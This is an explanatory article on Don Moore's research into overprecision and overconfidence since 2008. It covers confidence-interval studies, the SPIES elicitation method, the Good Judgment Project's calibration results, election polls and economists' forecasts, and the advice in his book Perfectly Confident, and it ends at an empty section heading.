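# Don Moore's research on overprecision since 2008 and his book Perfectly Confident

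## Overprecision and the search for its cause, 2008 to 2015

Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's judgment is accurate. Doctors who settle on a diagnosis too early may be overprecise, and so may investors who trade too often on market forecasts. Psychologists treat overprecision as one form of overconfidence, along with overestimating one's performance and overestimating one's rank among other people. It is the most persistent of the three, and researchers have struggled to explain it.

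Don Moore is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley's Haas School of Business, where he studies overconfidence and decision making. According to MDWiki's *Don A. Moore (academic)*, he received his doctorate from Northwestern University in 2000 and joined Berkeley in 2010.

### Three forms and two measures

Moore was at Carnegie Mellon University when he and the economist Paul Healy wrote *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), which sets out the distinctions his later work relies on. They illustrate these with a ten-question quiz. A student who thinks he got five answers right when he got three has overestimated his performance. If he also thinks his score is the best in the class, and half the class did better, he has overplaced himself. Overprecision is being too sure of an estimate, whether the estimate is high or low. Suppose 100 students are each at least 90% sure that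 they scored below five. At most about ten should be wrong. If twenty are wrong, the group is overprecise, even though every student expected a low score.

Researchers had routinely assumed that all this had one psychological cause. Part of the problem was how they measured it. In one standard method, respondents give a confidence interval, a range that they think contains the true value with a stated probability. For example, a person gives a low and a high figure for the length of the Nile and is supposed to be 90% sure that the true length lies between them. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right, so a well-calibrated person's 90% intervals should contain the answer nine times in ten. In the studies that Moore and Healy cite, the hit rate (the share of intervals that contain the answer) is below 50%.

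The other method measures item confidence, the stated probability that a particular answer is correct. A classic question asks whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and respondents choose an answer and give a probability between 50% and 100% that it is right. Confidence exceeds accuracy here too, but the result is ambiguous because being too sure of an answer means both expecting too high a score and trusting one's knowledge too much. To separate the two, respondents would need to be able to be too sure that they had done badly. That makes no sense with two options, because anyone certain that "precious stone" is wrong would have answered "liqueur". Roughly 74% of the studies of overestimation used this method.

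The findings also conflicted. On hard tasks, people overestimate their performance but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they do the reverse. A general tendency to think well of oneself cannot produce both patterns.

Moore and Healy's explanation does not assume that people are vain. People have imperfect information about their own scores and worse information about everybody else's, so they rely in part on what they expected beforehand. A person's score can be written as X = S + L, where S is the average score on the quiz and L is that person's own luck or skill. Someone who expected an average of m, and then learns that she scored x, will estimate the average of the others as βm + (1 − β)x. The weight β is v_L/(v_S + v_L), where v_S is the variance of her beliefs about how easy the quiz would be and v_L is the variance of individual luck and skill. If the two variances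 are equal, β is one half, and a student who expected 5 and scored 9 will suppose that the others got about 7. If the quiz was easy and everyone got 9, she has overplaced herself by two points even though her reasoning was sensible. On a hard quiz, the same reasoning leads to underplacement. Before she knows her own score, her estimate of it also moves towards m, though less far, so she underestimates her score on easy quizzes and overestimates it on hard ones.

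To test this, Moore and Healy had 82 participants each take 18 trivia quizzes, six easy, six medium and six hard. Participants reported their beliefs with eleven sliders rather than intervals, setting the probability of each possible score from 0 to 10. They did this for their own score and for that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. Each set of guesses paid 1 + 2p − Σp² dollars, where p is the probability placed on the actual score and Σp² is the sum of the squared probabilities for all eleven scores. Under this rule, a person earns the most, on average, by reporting honest beliefs.

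On the easy quizzes (average score 8.86), participants underestimated their scores by 0.22 points and overplaced themselves by 0.48. On the hard ones (average 0.71), they overestimated by 0.79 and underplaced by 1.36. Overprecision did not reverse in this way. From each set of sliders, Moore and Healy took the range of scores whose total probability came closest to 90%. These ranges averaged 90.5% confidence but contained the actual score 73.1% of the time, and confidence exceeded accuracy at every level of difficulty and in every round. The hit rate was 55.1% before the quiz and 85.6% just after it. Participants had some sense of their own ignorance, because those whose estimates were furthest off gave the widest ranges, but they did not make the ranges wide enough. Moore and Healy concede that their theory "has little to say" about why.

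### SPIES

Moore then developed a practical method, Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES), with his doctoral student Uriel Haran and the psychologist Carey Morewedge. People using SPIES assign a probability to every part of the range of possible answers. The three published the first experiments in 2010, and Haran's dissertation, *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, describes them in full.

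The researcher first divides the whole range of possible values into bins, with an open-ended bin at each end where the scale has no natural limit. The respondent then gives each bin a probability, and the probabilities must add up to 100%. An algorithm uses these probabilities to build an interval, so the respondent never states one. It starts with the most probable bin and adds neighbouring bins while the total stays at or below 90%, then takes just enough of the next most probable adjacent bin to reach exactly 90%.

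In an invented example, someone forecasting the high temperature a month from now gives 5% to the 40s Fahrenheit, 20% to the 50s, 40% to the 60s, 25% to the 70s, 8% to the 80s and 2% to anything hotter. To build a 90% interval, the algorithm starts with the 60s (40%), then adds the 70s (65%) and the 50s (85%). It takes the remaining five percentage points from the eight given to the 80s, which extends the interval a little over six degrees into that range. The interval therefore runs from 50°F to about 86°F. If the same person had simply named a range, it might well have stopped at 80°F.

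The experiments compared intervals built in this way with ordinary 90% intervals.

| Task | Hit rate, SPIES | Hit rate, ordinary intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 103 Pittsburgh residents forecast the local high temperature a month ahead | 88% | 74% |
| 116 online participants forecast the high temperature in Washington, DC, a month ahead | 74% | 29% |
| 334 people in Pittsburgh dated the first elections of twentieth-century US presidents | 77% | 54% |

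SPIES removed overprecision only in the first experiment. In the others, its intervals' hit rates were still 13 to 16 points below the 90% target, though much higher than 29% or 54%. The midpoints of the SPIES intervals were no closer to the truth, so the gain did not come from better guesses. In the presidents task, the intervals were simply twice as wide, about 36 years instead of 18.

Haran has some evidence that SPIES changed how people thought, and not only how they filled in the form. Participants who had used SPIES for eight presidents then gave wider ordinary intervals for the next eight, averaging 20.8 years, against 15.6 for people who gave ordinary intervals first. But the form plainly mattered too. In the Washington experiment, people who saw ten bins put some probability on 4.2 of them, and people who saw twenty bins used 6.4. Dividing the same range into twice as many bins should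 have doubled the number used, but it rose by only about half, so the width of a person's reported belief depended partly on the researcher's grid.

In *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2019) had people predict sports results or other participants' preferences, then measured their confidence with rating scales, likelihood judgments and wagers for money. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, writing out a full distribution usually made people more overconfident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed. The hit rates in the table still stand, because they concern intervals that an algorithm assembles, while Hu and Simmons measured confidence in a prediction already made. But their results suggest that SPIES is a better way to elicit estimates rather than a way to make people less overconfident. The forecasting tournament that Moore worked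 on from 2011 also used complete lists of outcomes.

### Certainty inferred from behaviour

Hardly anyone outside a laboratory states a 90% confidence interval, so a sceptic can fairly suspect that the low hit rates reflect an unfamiliar request. Mannes and Moore (2013), in *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, avoided this problem by inferring people's certainty from what they did. For example, a traveller who is unsure how long the drive to the airport takes should allow plenty of extra time, because missing the flight is much worse than waiting for it. If she allows little extra time, she must think she knows how long the drive takes.

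Participants estimated the high temperature in their city on randomly selected past dates, and good estimates earned lottery tickets towards a prize. Each person worked under three payoff rules. One rule rewarded estimates within a set margin of the truth on either side, another rewarded only those that were correct or too high within that margin, and the third rewarded only those that were correct or too low within it. Estimates under the two-sided rule showed how much a person actually knew about local temperatures, and estimates under the one-sided rules showed how much that person thought they knew.

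How far people shift their estimates indicates how certain they are. Suppose, using invented figures, that an estimate pays only if it is above the true temperature by no more than six degrees. Someone who is sure of the temperature to within one degree can add one degree to her best guess and expect to be paid every time. Someone whose errors often run to ten degrees does best by adding three, because the range of true temperatures that would earn the payment is then centred on her best guess. If she adds only one, she is acting as though her errors were small.

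People moved their estimates in the profitable direction, but they would have earned significantly more by moving them further. According to *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*, the Association for Psychological Science's press release on the three studies, the more confident participants were, the less they adjusted.

An obvious alternative explanation is that people are reluctant to move away from their best guess, however confident they are. Mannes and Moore responded to it in an article for the magazine *Significance*, which Curry (2013) excerpted in *I know I'm right (?)*. Participants who shifted too little also tended to give 90% intervals that were too narrow, and they reported more confidence in their knowledge of local temperatures. These correlations show that confidence contributes to the insufficient shifts, but they don't rule out a contribution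 from reluctance to leave the best guess.

Mannes and Moore also varied the feedback people received about their errors. Those who received none were the most confident and the most overprecise. Accurate feedback reduced the bias, but only false feedback that exaggerated people's errors by a factor of 2.5 removed it. This result casts doubt on the idea that experience alone will teach people how little they know, although they point out in the same article that weather forecasters, who constantly learn how their forecasts turned out, are quite well calibrated.

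### When the odds are known

By this point the natural explanation was that people's intervals are too narrow because their beliefs are too narrow. On this view, a person's subjective probability distribution, meaning the probabilities they assign to all possible values of an unknown quantity, is too concentrated around their favoured answer, and their interval accurately reflects that distribution. Moore, Carter and Yang (2015) tested this assumption directly in *Wide of the mark*. They asked people about chance events with known probabilities, so that they could compare each person's whole distribution with the correct one.

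One of the experiments used a quincunx, a board on which balls drop through rows of pegs into slots below. Most balls end near the middle and few at the edges, in proportions fixed by the laws of chance. The probabilities people reported for the slots were on average too flat, with too much weight on the unlikely outcomes. *Wide of the mark* presents this as contradicting the widely held view that overprecision arises from overly narrow distributions, which would have led people to put too much probability on the middle slots.

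Moore's own data from 2008 also came from full distributions, and their 90% intervals contained the right answer only 73% of the time. This can be consistent with the quincunx result, because an interval can miss for a reason other than its width. If a bell-shaped distribution has exactly the right spread but its centre is off by one standard deviation, its 90% interval will contain only about 74% of outcomes. There is little danger of this with a quincunx, since anyone can see where the middle is. With the Nile, or a quiz they have not yet taken, people have to guess the centre too, so their distributions should be wider to allow for error in that guess. The quincunx result is therefore evidence against a general habit of drawing distributions too narrow, but people may still make the more specific mistake of neglecting the chance that their best guess is wrong.

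The method may also contribute to the flatness. The Washington temperatures suggest that people shown a row of bins tend to spread probability across them. If so, this tendency would improve hit rates when people know too little, but make their distributions too flat when they could work out the correct one. Part of SPIES's success would then come from one error offsetting another.

### Rival explanations

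Moore, Elizabeth Tenney and Haran reviewed the field in a 2015 chapter, *Overprecision in Judgment*. The possible causes they weigh include anchoring and the wish to be informative, and there is evidence for and against each.

Anchoring is the tendency to start from an initial figure and adjust too little. When people set an interval, they would start at their best guess and not move far enough from it. The correlations that Mannes and Moore found are evidence against anchoring as a complete explanation, and an older result is stronger evidence. If the best guess acts as an anchor, making people state it first should narrow their intervals, but Haran lists this step among the techniques that earlier researchers had found to reduce overprecision.

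People try to be informative in ordinary conversation. A guest asked when he will arrive says "half past five or so" because "between five and eight", though safer, is useless. Dorst and Mandelkern develop this idea in *The case for overconfidence is overstated*. When people are asked for a range that contains the population of the United Kingdom, the wish to be informative pushes them toward a narrow one, which rules out more possibilities than a wide one. They don't face this pressure when asked how confident they are that the population exceeds 60 million, because "95%" rules out no more possibilities than "50%" does.

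This explains several findings that simple overconfidence does not. People give intervals of about the same width whether they are asked for 50%, 90% or 99% confidence. In one study that Dorst and Mandelkern cite, people gave ten 90% intervals and then guessed that about six of them were right, which suggests that they never had the 90% confidence that researchers attributed to them. In another, 80% intervals contained the true value 39% of the time when people named a range, and 57% when they gave the two end points as separate judgments. The quincunx result also fits, since people's beliefs looked broad there when they weren't asked for a range.

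Haran's first experiment fits less well. It also had people give the end points separately. The resulting intervals were wider (33 degrees against 24), but their hit rate was the same 74%.

A reader of the essay objected that someone who understands what a 90% interval is, and who stands to gain by giving a good one, has no excuse for giving a narrow one. Dorst replied that most studies offer no such gain and that it is hard to arrange. People who are paid for each hit will widen their ranges without limit, and if the payment depends on overall calibration, their best strategy is to give nine absurdly wide ranges and one that is certain to miss. This is easier to fix than it looks, because charging people for the width of the interval plus twenty times the distance of any miss makes an honest 90% interval their best answer. The larger problem for the informativeness account is that Moore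 and Healy paid people for honest distributions in 2008, without asking for a range, and still found overprecision.

Limited memory is another possible cause. In the naive sampling model, people recall a few similar cases and assume that the full set varies only as much as those few, which usually understates the variation. *Predicting Overprecision in Range Estimation* tests this model but still describes the underlying causes as unclear. Moore and Healy chose sliders partly because displaying every possible score removes that demand on memory. Even with all eleven scores on the screen and a financial incentive to answer honestly, the 90% ranges participants gave before the quiz missed 45% of the time. Moore had no general theory to explain this until 2022.

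## Open-minded thinking and studies of real forecasts, from 2011

Researchers had no agreed explanation for overprecision, but they could still ask who is less prone to it and when it shrinks. One promising trait was actively open-minded thinking (AOT), a disposition to look for evidence against a favoured belief, consider other views and give a problem enough time. In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) tested whether people with this disposition make better estimates.

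Moore's former doctoral student Haran co-wrote that paper without him. Another co-author, Barbara Mellers, is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked with Moore on the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won a US government forecasting tournament begun in 2011.

### Looking again before answering

In the first study, 183 Americans saw a scatter of objects on a screen for four seconds, for example 47 balls in four colours. They could look again as often as they liked. Then they said which kind of object was most common and how sure they were, and gave an 80% interval for the total number. After four of these tasks, they rated their agreement with seven statements that measure AOT, such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" (agreement lowers the score).

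The 80% intervals contained the true number only 52% of the time. But the same people were well calibrated about the most common object: they were 69% confident on average and right 72% of the time. Those with higher AOT scores looked more often and did better on both questions. Each extra point on the seven-point AOT scale was associated with about 0.45 more hits in four intervals, or 11 percentage points. AOT alone accounted for only 8% of the variation between people in interval hits, 6% in the number of looks and 3% in correct choices. Grit, enjoyment of hard thinking and the wish to find the best option rather than a good enough one did not predict accuracy.

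In the second study, Haran and colleagues gave 220 people the same tasks but fixed the number of looks at two, five or eight. AOT no longer predicted how well people did. The researchers conclude that open-minded people had done better in the first study because they gathered more information, and that they were no better at using the information they had.

That explanation works better for the choices than for the intervals. The second study assigned the number of looks at random, which makes it a direct test of whether looking more improves estimates. People chose correctly 61% of the time after two looks and 72% after five. Their intervals didn't improve, with hit rates of 41% after two looks, 41% after five and 37% after eight. The researchers suggest that fatigue might explain why eight looks were no better than five, but it is a poor explanation for why five were no better than two.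 The people who chose to look again in the first study may have had better intervals for some other reason, such as counting more carefully each time.

The third study used a more realistic task, in which two hundred people predicted the winners of ten American football games from an unidentified past season. Before each prediction, they could click for up to ten facts about the teams, such as their records and injuries. They asked for about two facts per game and were 71% confident on average, but were right only 56.5% of the time. People with higher AOT scores again gathered more information. In the six games that the team with the better record won, they also predicted more accurately and were less overconfident. They were no less confident than other people, so their lower overconfidence came from being right more often.

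In the other four games, which were upsets, AOT did not help and may have hurt slightly. The more facts people had requested, the worse they did (a correlation of −0.50, against +0.31 in the six games without upsets). This does not count much against open-mindedness, because nobody can know before kick-off which games will be upsets, and sorting games by their results guarantees that following the evidence will appear to help in one group and hurt in the other. Forecasters are better judged on all ten games. Someone who always picked the team with the better record would have got six right, compared with five for a coin toss and 5.65 for the average participant. Gathering facts was therefore sensible, but it could help only a little.

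All three studies measured AOT with a questionnaire, and none tried to make anyone more open-minded, so they can't show that training people to think this way would improve their calibration. Haran and colleagues still recommend such training if it can work. They also suggest that SPIES may succeed by making everyone consider the alternatives that open-minded people consider anyway.

Some later evidence supports the link. Mellers and other members of the Good Judgment Project reported in 2015 that actively open-minded thinkers were better-calibrated forecasters. But overconfidence may not be a stable trait that actively open-minded thinking could predict. In a poster from Berkeley's Haas School, Li (2024) compared people's overconfidence in forecasting baseball games, solving visual puzzles and guessing strangers' weights. People who overestimated or overplaced themselves on one task did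 not reliably do so on another. Overprecision may be more stable, depending on how researchers elicit it, but different measures of it agreed less than they should if they all captured the same thing. In the first study by Haran and colleagues, for example, participants were overprecise in their intervals but well calibrated in their choices.

### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, set up the tournament to find out whether numerical forecasts of world events could be useful. Five research groups recruited their own forecasters and sent IARPA daily probabilities. After two years, the Good Judgment Project was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four.

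Moore helped to analyse why. He wrote *Psychological strategies for winning geopolitical forecasting tournaments* (2014) with Mellers, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and ten others. Using the first two years of data, the paper reports that forecasters became more accurate when the project trained them, put them in teams, or grouped the best of them together. Moore then led a study of the forecasters' confidence with Swift and other colleagues. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017) analyses 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years.

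A typical question was whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope. IARPA chose questions whose answers were important and hard to predict, and avoided events that looked less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Forecasters gave a probability to every possible outcome and could update their forecasts until the question closed. Questions stayed open for 114 days on average.

The project scored them with the Brier score, which measures how far a forecast's probabilities are from what happened. In its original form, the score is the sum of the squared differences between each outcome's probability and 1 (if it happened) or 0 (if it didn't). Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a president will win re-election and a 20% chance that he will lose. If he wins, her score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. If he loses, it is (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28. Lower scores are better,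 and a forecast of 50% for each outcome always scores 0.5. Another common form counts only one of the two squares on yes-or-no questions, which halves every score.

Moore and Healy's 2008 payment rule was based on the same score. It paid two dollars minus the Brier score, so the incentive to be honest is the same. A forecaster who believes the chance is 80% can expect an average score of 0.32 if she reports 80% and 0.40 if she reports 100%.

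In the last week of each question, the forecasters' average Brier score was 0.14. Moore and colleagues compare this with 0.13 for meteorologists forecasting the next day's rain, but they don't say which form of the score they used, and the comparison is valid only if both figures use the same one. The Brier score depends on people's knowledge as well as their calibration, so the researchers measured calibration separately by comparing the probability each forecaster gave to the outcome they considered most likely with how often those outcomes occurred.

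Average confidence was 65.4% and the hit rate was 63.3%, so the forecasters were overconfident by 2.1 percentage points. (The figure in the paper's abstract is 3%.) Forecasters claimed total certainty in 7.8% of their forecasts, but only 84% of these came true, while forecasts with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. If every forecast counts equally, the certain ones contributed about 1.2 of the 2.1 points. Extreme forecasts did worst when people made them soon after a question opened.

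The researchers had randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive training or not. The hour-long training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, average different opinions and use statistical models where they could. It also warned them against both overconfidence and excessive caution. Trainees took a short test, rated their confidence in their answers and found out how many were right.

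| Condition | Average confidence | Hit rate | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

An hour of training reduced confidence by about one and a half points and made people slightly more accurate. Its effect on overconfidence lasted through the forecasting year. Working in teams raised the hit rate by about two points but also made people a little more confident. Without training, being in a team did not significantly reduce overconfidence.

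### Why were they so well calibrated?

Even the forecasters who worked alone without training were only 4.3 points overconfident. Moore and colleagues cite an average of 9 points in earlier studies and 12 among the political experts whom Tetlock had followed for years. The hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence tends to be greatest on hard questions, should have made the tournament's figure larger.

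The experiment cannot show what caused this result, because the likely causes were present in all four conditions. Everyone had to consider every outcome, got regular scores, and could see their rank on a leaderboard. The forecasters were also unusual. More than 60% had a master's degree or a doctorate, and most spent several hours a week on the task for a payment of $150 to $250 a year. Moore and colleagues doubt that education made the difference, since it only weakly predicted performance among their forecasters. But fewer than 1% of them lacked a college degree, so comparisons within the group are weak evidence of how they differ from everybody else.

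Feedback is the most natural explanation, and Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that it mattered, but forecasters did not become better calibrated as they received more of it. Their calibration was good from the start, and people in their first, second and third years were about equally well calibrated. The researchers suggest that gains from experience might have offset a gradual fading of the training's effects, though they call this speculation, and it wouldn't explain why the untrained forecasters did well so early. Knowing they will be scored may be enough to make people careful, whatever they learn from the score, but the study had no unscored group to test this.

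About two-thirds of the tournament's questions had only two possible answers, and Moore and Healy had warned that confidence in such answers mixes overprecision with overestimation. Asking people how confident they are in an answer also tends to produce smaller errors than asking them for an interval, as it did for the people counting coloured balls. So the tournament shows that people can judge quite accurately how likely they are to be right about a political event, but not that they would have given good 90% intervals for a quantity like next year's oil price.

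In the second year, forecasters ranked their knowledge of each question against that of the other forecasters by placing themselves in one of five equal groups. The average should have been 3 but was 2.44, so they underplaced themselves, while being slightly overconfident in their forecasts. This is much as Moore and Healy's theory predicts for a hard task. Self-rated experts did not do noticeably better than others.

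### Polls and professional economists

Pollsters also attach a level of confidence to their results. If a poll of 800 likely voters puts a candidate at 50% with a margin of error of 3.5 points, people usually take this to mean there is a 95% chance that her true support is between 46.5% and 53.5%. According to Laura Counts of Berkeley Haas, Aditya Kotak, a student in Moore's lab, wondered whether polls were as accurate as their margins implied. In *Election polls are 95% confident but only 60% accurate* (2022), Kotak and Moore checked 1,931 polls from the four US presidential election cycles between 2008 and 2020.

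These polls gave 6,654 estimates of candidates' vote shares. In the last week before an election, the 95% intervals contained the actual result about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% a year before the election. To reach 95%, pollsters would have had to double their margins of error in the final week and more than triple them a year out. Accuracy did not decline over the four cycles, despite the widespread belief that polling had become worse.

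Early polls are a harsh test, because they typically ask how people would vote if the election were held today. Polls from the final week are a fairer test, and Kotak and Moore say these miss because the margin of error covers only the chance that a random sample is unrepresentative. It does not account for supporters of one candidate refusing to answer, a list of voters that leaves some people out, or mistakes in processing the data. Undecided voters add a further gap between polls and results, because they appear only in the polls.

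The 60% figure is less precise than one would expect from the number of polls, because they cover only 14 contests and polls of the same contest tend to miss in the same direction. It also differs from a measure of a person's overprecision, because a margin of error comes from a formula, and a pollster may know that it is too narrow as a forecast. Still, anyone who reads the margin as a forecast will be too sure of the result.

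In a second study, 217 people read about a poll taken a day, three months or a year before an election, and said how sure they were that the result would match it. Their average confidence was 60%, well below the polls' official 95% but above the 50% that past accuracy justified. When the poll was shown in the common format, a percentage with a margin of error, confidence significantly exceeded past accuracy only for polls taken a year ahead. People's main mistake was to trust early polls too much, and telling them how often such polls had been right did not correct it. However, everyone saw the formats in the same order and learned the track record only after answering five similar questions, so they may have stuck to their earlier answers.

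Professional economists did far worse than the tournament's forecasters. Every quarter, the Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists how likely figures such as economic growth are to fall within each of several ranges. Moore and his co-author Campbell analysed 16,559 of these forecasts, going back to 1968. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports that the economists were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time, compared with 84% in the tournament. They were too sure of their predictions of both good and bad outcomes, and Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's summary of the study, *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), notes that they were not particularly optimistic about the economy.

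The 30-point gap is striking because the survey shares two features with the tournament. The economists spread their probabilities over a full list of outcomes, and they regularly learn from published statistics how they did. Neither feature ensures good calibration. Part of the difference may come from how far ahead they were looking. Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared the stated uncertainty of forecasters in the same survey with the size of their errors. The two matched on average for shorter-run forecasts, but not for forecasts more than a year ahead. Most tournament questions closed within a year, and forecasters could keep updating their answers until then.

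Campbell and Moore found that experience did not eliminate the economists' overprecision either, because those with more experience were right more often but also more confident. In *Learning to be overprecise*, Merkle and Schreiber (2024) analyzed over 40,000 interval forecasts from 20 years of a survey of financial professionals. The group was overprecise throughout and showed no sign of learning. Individuals widened their intervals after a miss and narrowed them after a hit, but not by enough to become well calibrated.

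Simple arithmetic shows why such responses can fall short. If a forecaster widens her intervals after each miss by the same proportion as she narrows them after each hit, they will end up being right about half the time. To keep her hit rate at 90%, she would have to widen them after each miss by about nine times as much as she narrows them after each hit.

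## Perfectly Confident and the case for calibrated confidence, 2020

Experience alone did not make the economists well calibrated, so anyone who wants to know how far to trust their own judgment needs other methods. Moore offers general readers several in *Perfectly Confident* (2020). He also argues against the common self-help advice that more confidence is always better.

### Why accuracy?

Moore knows that advice well. He read self-help books avidly when he was young, and he later taught alongside Tony Robbins, the motivational speaker whose followers walk across hot coals to overcome their fears. In *Don Moore, Professor & Confidence Researcher*, a Here at Haas podcast interview from Berkeley's business school, Moore recalls charging across the coals. He was so excited that he forgot the instruction to clean the embers off properly, and he burned his feet. His confidence that he could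 cross was justified because, as Krueger and Heck (2021) point out in *The End of Overconfidence*, their review of the book, anyone who follows the instructions can do it.

Moore uses "confidence" to mean a belief about how well one will do, how one compares with others, or how likely one is to be right. Such beliefs can be true or false. Self-worth is different. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The Perils of Overconfidence*, he encourages people to feel good about themselves, as long as they don't deceive themselves about things like their bank balance.

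Too much confidence and too little are both harmful. *Bobby Orig's Book Review*, a digest of the book, retells Moore's story of Jeffrey Rubin, a psychologist who studied why people persist with failing plans. Rubin had climbed 99 of New England's hundred highest peaks when he set out for the last one in 1995. Cloud closed in and his companion turned back, but Rubin went on alone and died of exposure. The harm from too little confidence is usually harder to see, as when people don't apply for a job they would have got. New students at Moore's business school often feel like impostors because they don't know that others are struggling too. Moore advises them to ask second-year students about their own early doubts.

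Confident people do tend to succeed, which makes the self-help advice sound plausible. Moore replies that ability often produces both the confidence and the success, and that stories about confident winners leave out the confident people who failed.

The philosopher William James made a better case for confidence. He imagined himself trapped in the Alps, where the only way out was to leap across a crevasse, and argued that believing he could do it would make success more likely. Moore accepts this, and says that if believing you can make the jump enables you to make it, the belief is accurate and you are not overconfident.

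That answer doesn't cover every case. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hiker has a 50% chance of clearing a crevasse if she judges her chances accurately, and a 60% chance if she is convinced they are 90%. Her conviction is false, but if she has to jump, she is better off with it. If she could walk round instead, the same conviction might lead her to take a 40% risk of falling that she would otherwise refuse. The case for accuracy therefore depends on how far confidence improves performance, and on whether people still have a decision to make.

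### The techniques

One of Moore's techniques is to ask "Wanna bet?", a question he takes from the professional poker player Annie Duke. Someone who has to put money on a belief will ask how likely it is to be true, why it might be wrong, and what the person on the other side of the bet knows.

When Moore was finishing his doctorate and terrified of not finding a job, his mentor, Max Bazerman, offered him a bet in the form of insurance. Moore would pay $5,000, and Bazerman would pay him $90,000, the going salary for a new professor, if no university hired him. On average, the policy was worth its price only if Moore's chance of unemployment was above 5.6% (5,000/90,000). Moore declined, and had to admit that he expected to get a job. Accepting would have revealed less about his expectations, because people often have good reason to pay more than the average payout to avoid a disaster.

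Moore also recommends giving a probability to every possible outcome instead of predicting a single one. When he and his wife planned their wedding, they estimated the chance that each guest would come, and the number who came exactly matched the venue's capacity. This was partly luck. If 150 people each have an 80% chance of coming, independently, the average turnout is 120, but the actual number will be off by five or more over a third of the time, so a couple with 120 seats should invite fewer than 150 people.

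Once people have probabilities, they can work out the expected value of each option, which is the average of its possible results weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a woman has to move out while a builder replaces her kitchen. A flat costs $500 a week if she books it now, but $1,200 for each week she has to add at the end. The builder says the job will take four weeks. At first she thinks there is an 80% chance of that and a 20% chance that it will take five.

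Then she asks why she might be wrong. She takes what psychologists call the outside view by finding out how long similar jobs took other people. She now gives four weeks a 20% chance, five weeks 25%, six weeks 25%, seven weeks 15% and eight weeks 15%.

| Weeks booked | Expected cost, first estimate | Expected cost, revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2,240 | $4,160 |
| 5 | $2,500 | $3,700 |
| 6 | $3,000 | $3,540 |
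| 7 | $3,500 | $3,680 |
| 8 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

If she books six weeks, she pays $3,000. She then has a 15% chance of needing one more week and a 15% chance of needing two, which adds $540 on average. Her first estimate made four weeks look cheapest, but if the revised estimate is right, booking six instead saves her $620 on average.

Moore also tells people to write down their forecasts and check later whether the things they called 50% likely happened about half the time.

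The evidence for these techniques is uneven. The forecasting tournament's training, which taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, reduced overconfidence in a randomised experiment. SPIES improved people's intervals by making them consider every outcome, but Hu and Simmons found that writing out a distribution usually made people more confident in a prediction they had already made. Keeping score has less support, because neither the tournament's forecasters nor the economists became better calibrated with experience.

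Moore's advice to define terms clearly also has experimental support. In a 1981 study he discusses, 93% of American drivers put themselves in the top half for skill. In a later study, overplacement shrank substantially when people rated themselves on specific skills such as checking blind spots. These experiments test single techniques, and none shows whether people who adopt the whole set make better decisions.

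Krueger and Heck object to Moore's claim that every sensible decision must rest on expected value. They point out that calibration and risk are separate, so a well-calibrated decision can still be very risky. Moore's own example is a project with a 90% chance of failure but an enormous payoff, which he thinks a company should be willing to take on every day. That is good advice for a company that can afford many such projects, but one that stakes everything on a single project has a 90% chance of going bankrupt, even if the project's expected value is high.

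### Does optimism improve performance?

Most people seem to think the hiker should be optimistic once she has to jump. In *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015) asked participants what various people should believe about their chances of success. Participants recommended a roughly accurate belief for someone with decisions to make, but recommended overstating the chances by about eight percentage points for someone who needed motivation to work hard.

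The researchers then tested whether optimism helps. In one experiment, 102 people guessed the ages of strangers in photographs. After a practice round, the researchers told some of them, chosen at random, to expect 70% on the real test, and told the rest to expect 30%. Afterward, the first group expected to get 66% right and the second 44%. Other participants, who knew that the groups differed only in what the researchers had told them, predicted how each group would score and could win money for accurate predictions.

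The researchers repeated the experiment with maths problems and with *Where's Waldo?* puzzles, in which people search a crowded picture for one character.

| Test | Actual score, optimists | Actual score, pessimists | Predicted score, optimists | Predicted score, pessimists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 43% | 39% | 61% | 47% |
| Maths, online | 45% | 44% | 67% | 55% |
| Maths, Berkeley students | 54% | 54% | 76% | 47% |
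| Maths, second online group | 38% | 45% | 65% | 50% |
| Waldos found, out of 12 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 8.1 | 6.1 |

The optimists never did significantly better. In the second online maths test they did worse, though this was probably because the pessimists happened to be better at maths. The results rule out gains as large as people predicted, but not small ones. For instance, the margin of error in the age test runs from a loss of two points to a gain of nine.

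Optimism did make people persist longer in the search for Waldo, with optimists averaging 15.0 minutes and pessimists 12.4. Persistence had less chance to matter in the other tests, since the maths tests that set a limit for each problem allowed only 90 seconds. Tenney and colleagues accept that optimism could help more where success depends purely on effort, and The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, cautioned that the study does not show optimism to be useless as a broad approach to life. A test of endurance would be more informative. Moore told Here at Haas that he had run one, in which people squeezed a grip meter for as long as they could, and found no benefit, but the 2015 paper does not report it.

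Confidence can also reduce effort. Jeffrey Vancouver and his colleagues had people play Mastermind, a game of guessing hidden coloured pegs, on a computer that secretly made winning easier for some of them. Those players became more confident, then did worse than the others once the help stopped. So although confidence can encourage people to keep searching for Waldo, it may lead students to stop studying for an exam.

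### Confidence and status

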